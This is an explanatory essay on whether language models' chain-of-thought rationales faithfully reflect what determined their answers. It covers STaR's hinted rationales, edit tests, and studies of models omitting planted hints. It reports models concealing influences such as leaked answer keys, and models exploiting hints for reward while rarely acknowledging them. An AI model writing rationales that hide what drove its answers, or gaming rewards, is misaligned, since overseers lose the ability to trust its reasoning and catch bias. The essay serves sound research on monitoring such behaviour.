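A checker can establish that every step of a rationale is correct, but not that the model used those steps to reach its answer. A rationale is faithful if it reflects what determined the answer, whether or not the reasoning is sound. A rationale can be sound, faithful, both, or neither, as the cake question shows.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
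|---|---|---|
| Sound | The model multiplies 2 trays by 2 cakes, and the product determines its answer | The model recalls that the answer is 4, then writes out the multiplication |
| Unsound | The model adds 2 trays to 2 cakes, and the sum determines its answer | The model recalls that the answer is 4, then writes out the addition |

The two rationales in each row could be identical word for word. A reader can judge whether a rationale is sound from its text, but needs evidence about how the model produced it to judge whether it is faithful.

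### What the latent-variable model leaves open

In the latent-variable model, the rationale always determines the answer, because the check c reads the answer off the end of the text. In an example from Phan and colleagues, the model's answer is "(a)" if the rationale ends with "The answer is (a)". This makes the last sentence decisive, but not the steps before it. Let s be those steps and a the final statement:

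p(z|x) = p(s|x) p(a|x,s)

The model can use both the question x and the steps when it generates the answer a. If the steps have no effect on the answer, the second factor reduces to p(a|x). Trained samplers that paste in the correct answer are an extreme case.

Raising the likelihood of the correct answer encourages the model to use a rationale only on questions it can't answer without one. GPT-J reached 60.0% on CommonsenseQA after training on answers alone, so it had little need for a rationale on most of those questions.

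Zelikman and colleagues acknowledged that a model could easily pick an answer at once and then write a rationale to justify it, which would let it give unbiased rationales for biased choices. They also describe an encouraging example, in which the model was asked where a woman might store her sunglasses. It answered "purse" and explained that sunglasses are stored in purses, without mentioning gender. But the rationale could have looked the same if the word "woman" had influenced the choice.

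*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) provides evidence that models can settle on an answer early. A linear probe, a simple formula fitted to the model's internal activations, could predict the final answer before the model had written any of its rationale. This doesn't prove that the steps had no effect, since the reasoning could still have changed an initial guess.

### Text written backwards from the answer

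During rationalization, the hint strongly influences the model's answer, but the stored text reads as if the steps alone had led to it. Some of the training data may therefore have been unfaithful when the model wrote it.

Zelikman and colleagues print ten randomly chosen hinted rationales from GPT-J before fine-tuning. Three restate the question and then give the answer without any argument. For a question about what would easily hide a snake, the model wrote that the answer must be something that would hide a snake, and that the answer is thick forest. In another of the ten, about where a town's courthouse is likely to be, the model argued only about the capital city, one of the other options, and then chose "center of town".

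Training on such text could teach a model to ignore its own steps. Nothing earlier in the rationale suggests a forest before the words "thick forest" appear, so the model can make those words more probable only by learning to produce them from the question. The courthouse rationale also trains the model to give an answer that the rationale's argument doesn't support.

A rationale written with the answer known can still be valid, because an argument's validity doesn't depend on how its writer found it. Mathematicians often work backwards from the result they want and then write the proof forwards. A correct scratchpad for 624 + 259 is the same whether or not its writer already knew that the sum was 883. Scratchpads generated with the answer as a hint helped GPT-J learn to add, including some numbers longer than any in its training data, so such text can teach a method that works when the answer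 isn't given.

The addition experiments also partly support the concern. Zelikman and colleagues note that a wrong scratchpad was less likely to lead to a wrong sum when the model had the hint, presumably because the model sometimes copied the sum regardless of its working. The effect of rationalization on faithfulness may therefore depend on whether the steps written with the hint derive the answer, as a correct scratchpad does, or only surround a supplied one.

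### An experiment to separate the two views

A direct test would be to fine-tune two copies of one model on the same questions, one with hinted rationales and the other with unhinted ones, all ending in the correct answer. Each copy would then write rationales for new questions. A program would alter a step, for instance by changing "2 trays" to "3 trays", and let the model continue. If the answer changed from 4 to 6, that would show that the altered step influenced it, while an unexplained answer of 4 would suggest that the step didn't. If the hinted copy kept its original answer more often, the concern would be justified. The copies should also be about equally accurate without a rationale, because a model that can already answer correctly without the steps has less need for them.

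No one appears to have published this comparison for a model trained with STaR. The matched copies of Qwen3-8B that Lee, Lee and colleagues trained on hinted and unhinted maths solutions would be suitable for it.

Peng and colleagues compared hinted and unhinted reasoning as training data, though they judged only the quality of the trained models' responses. On ArenaHard, a set of open-ended requests, models trained on ordinary hinted reasoning scored 44.0, compared with 45.2 for unhinted reasoning. Their method of planning first also used the response as input, yet it scored 48.2, or 55.1 with a fine-tuned teacher, so seeing the answer was evidently not harmful in itself on these tasks.

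Qwen3-8B's score on the 2025 AIME fell from 70.0% to 33.3% after ordinary hinted training. However, the training data contained no comparable maths, and the comparison doesn't include a model trained on unhinted reasoning.

In *SCOTT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured faithfulness after training on hinted rationales. A 20-billion-parameter teacher wrote rationales with the correct answer in its prompt, and a 3-billion-parameter student learned to write a rationale and then an answer. Human raters found that only 48% of the teacher's greedily decoded rationales for yes-or-no questions supported the answer. In one rationale, the teacher wrote that someone with back pain would not enjoy picking strawberries because the back is part of the body and not a fruit.

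To get better rationales, they favoured tokens that became more probable when the teacher saw the correct answer. Each token t received a bonus of

log [P(t | correct answer) / P(t | empty or wrong answer)]

The share of supportive rationales rose to 58% with the empty answer and 63% with the wrong one. This bonus has the opposite effect to importance weighting, which favours text the model would also write without the answer, so it probably moves the data further from the posterior. The students still generally became more faithful by the paper's measure, with similar accuracy, so matching the posterior is a different goal from making rationales faithful.

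The measure is how much a student's rationale helps another model predict the student's answer. A student that chose its answer first and then wrote a justification to fit it would also score well. In a second technique from the paper, which addresses the cause of this problem more directly, the teacher writes a rationale for a wrong answer and the student learns to give that answer after reading it. The same question then requires different answers after different rationales, so the student can't rely on the question alone.

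This training raised the faithfulness score further. Correcting a student's rationales also improved its answers more, which is better evidence that the student was using them. Evidently, a student trained on hinted rationales can still reason faithfully if training makes its answer depend on the steps. But every student that learned from the teacher was trained on hinted rationales, so we can't tell from this experiment what the hint itself contributed.

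### What edits can measure

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) introduced several ways to edit a rationale: cutting it short, inserting a mistake, replacing steps with filler such as "(...)", and paraphrasing it. If the answer stays the same after a cut or a mistake, the missing or altered content may not have mattered. Paraphrasing tests whether the exact wording carries a hidden message, and the experiments found no sign that such messages contributed much to accuracy.

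An unchanged answer is ambiguous, however, because the model may have corrected the mistake, or the remaining steps may have contained enough information to reach the answer. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) counts everything after a given step as unfaithful if replacing it with filler doesn't change the answer. By that rule, a sentence that only repeats "2 × 2 = 4" is unfaithful, although it misrepresents nothing.

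The tests also measure different properties. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to do better on the test that cuts rationales short. The model's score rose by 0.050 on that test and by 0.062 on the filler test, but fell by 0.015 on the paraphrasing test. In *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-3.5's faithfulness on algebra questions was 0.64 before fine-tuning and between 0.60 and 0.65 after each of three fine-tuning methods.

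*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) measured how well each rationale's concepts aligned with features of the model's internal activations, and how much the rationale causally affected the answer. For Gemma-2-2B, the correlation between high scores on the two measures was only 0.04 to 0.12 across three datasets. A rationale can apparently be about the right concepts and still have little influence on the answer.

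### Training on irrelevant traces

STaR's models beat models trained to answer directly, so Zelikman and colleagues conclude that writing a rationale improves the answers. But text can improve an answer without explaining it. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each example contained a maze, a trace of the A* search algorithm, and a correct path. In a second dataset, they shuffled the traces so that each maze came with a correctly formatted trace for a different maze. An answer filter would keep all these examples, because their paths are still correct.

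| Training data | Correct paths (%) | Valid traces among correct paths (%) | Correct paths after GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0 | – | – |
| Correct traces | 79.9 | 97.7 | 89.6 |
| Shuffled traces | 83.3 | 0 | 99.5 |

A program counted a trace as valid only if it could replay the whole search on the given maze and arrive at the same path. Training on shuffled traces raised accuracy slightly more than training on correct ones, although the model trained on shuffled traces wrote no valid traces. The improvement therefore can't have come from learning to carry out A* in the trace. One possibility is that the extra tokens let the network do more computation before it writes the path, whatever those tokens appear to mean.

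Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the consistency of the traces matters more than their meaning. Accuracy fell when they shuffled a small share of the traces, but recovered as the share approached 100%. This might explain why bad scratchpads harmed STaR's addition runs at higher temperatures, where the training data probably mixed them with good ones.

The GRPO stage is closest to self-taught reasoning because it rewards the model's own attempts based only on their answers. For the model in the table that learned from correct traces, about 98% of correct answers still had valid traces after this stage. On a second type of maze, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. These experiments didn't use STaR or hinted rationales, and a search trace is far more rigid than ordinary language. Valmeekam and colleagues report largely consistent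 results from fine-tuning the pretrained Qwen3-8B.

### Whether models admit to using hints

Other tests change the question instead of the rationale. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues put misleading cues into prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the cues changed models' answers, but the rationales didn't mention them.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models, which learn to write long rationales before they answer. They planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reinforcement learning on answers raised these rates only modestly before they levelled off. When training led a model to exploit hints for reward, it acknowledged them less than 2%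 of the time.

Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong option, and a hint counted as influential if the model switched to that option. The table gives the share of the 10,276 cases with an influential hint in which the rationale acknowledged the hint, according to two automatic methods.

| Source of the hinted answer | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge (%) | Keyword search, then a panel of three models (%) |
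|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grading system | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Unauthorized access to the answer key | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The two methods differ by 43 points on the professor hint. The keyword search counts any mention of the professor, while the judge assesses whether the rationale depends on the hint. The ranking of the hints also changes with the method, and the professor hint has the second-lowest rate by one and the highest by the other. According to the judge, the models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic test. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possibly updated model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Some answers may also have switched for reasons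 unrelated to the hint, and the test would wrongly count those rationales as unfaithful.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a rationale can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to look for arguments for option B, and those arguments might then determine its answer. The rationale would leave out the opinion but correctly report the arguments. This is a less serious failure than writing steps that had no influence on the answer, but the reader still wouldn't learn that the professor's opinion played a part.

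These studies bear on STaR only indirectly. Young studied models trained mainly by reinforcement learning, in some cases combined with fine-tuning on examples, and didn't test rationalization. The closest parallel may be an experiment Young cites, in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Rationalization also provides a helpful hint, and STaR's worked examples show the model how to use it without mentioning it.

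*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models are significantly more likely than other models to describe the cues that influenced them. The paper suggests that rewards based on fixed rules may encourage this, but it doesn't isolate their effect.

### Using rationales for oversight

A sound rationale can be enough for a reader who only wants to know whether an answer is right. A valid proof establishes its conclusion even if the model guessed the conclusion first. Faithfulness matters when the reader wants to know why the model gave its answer, for instance to detect bias or predict how the model will behave on another question.

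An overseer can act on a rationale that openly relies on a leaked answer key, but a rationale that doesn't mention the key is weak evidence that the model ignored it. It also matters whether the overseer reads the model's reasoning or only its final response. In Young's keyword counts, acknowledgments appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%.

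Training can encourage models to disclose what influenced their answers. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) trains models to write rationales that help a second model predict their answers to altered questions. In one example, a planted comment marked a wrong answer to a physics question as correct. The trained model wrote that this answer "seems wrong physically" but openly deferred to the comment.

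STaR's answer filter creates no such incentive, since it treats a rationale that states the real influence the same as one that omits it. An overseer who suspects a particular influence can test for it by changing the question. For the sunglasses question, the overseer could replace "woman" with "man" and run the model several times on each version. If the answers differ consistently but the rationales never mention gender, the rationales omit something that affected the choice.
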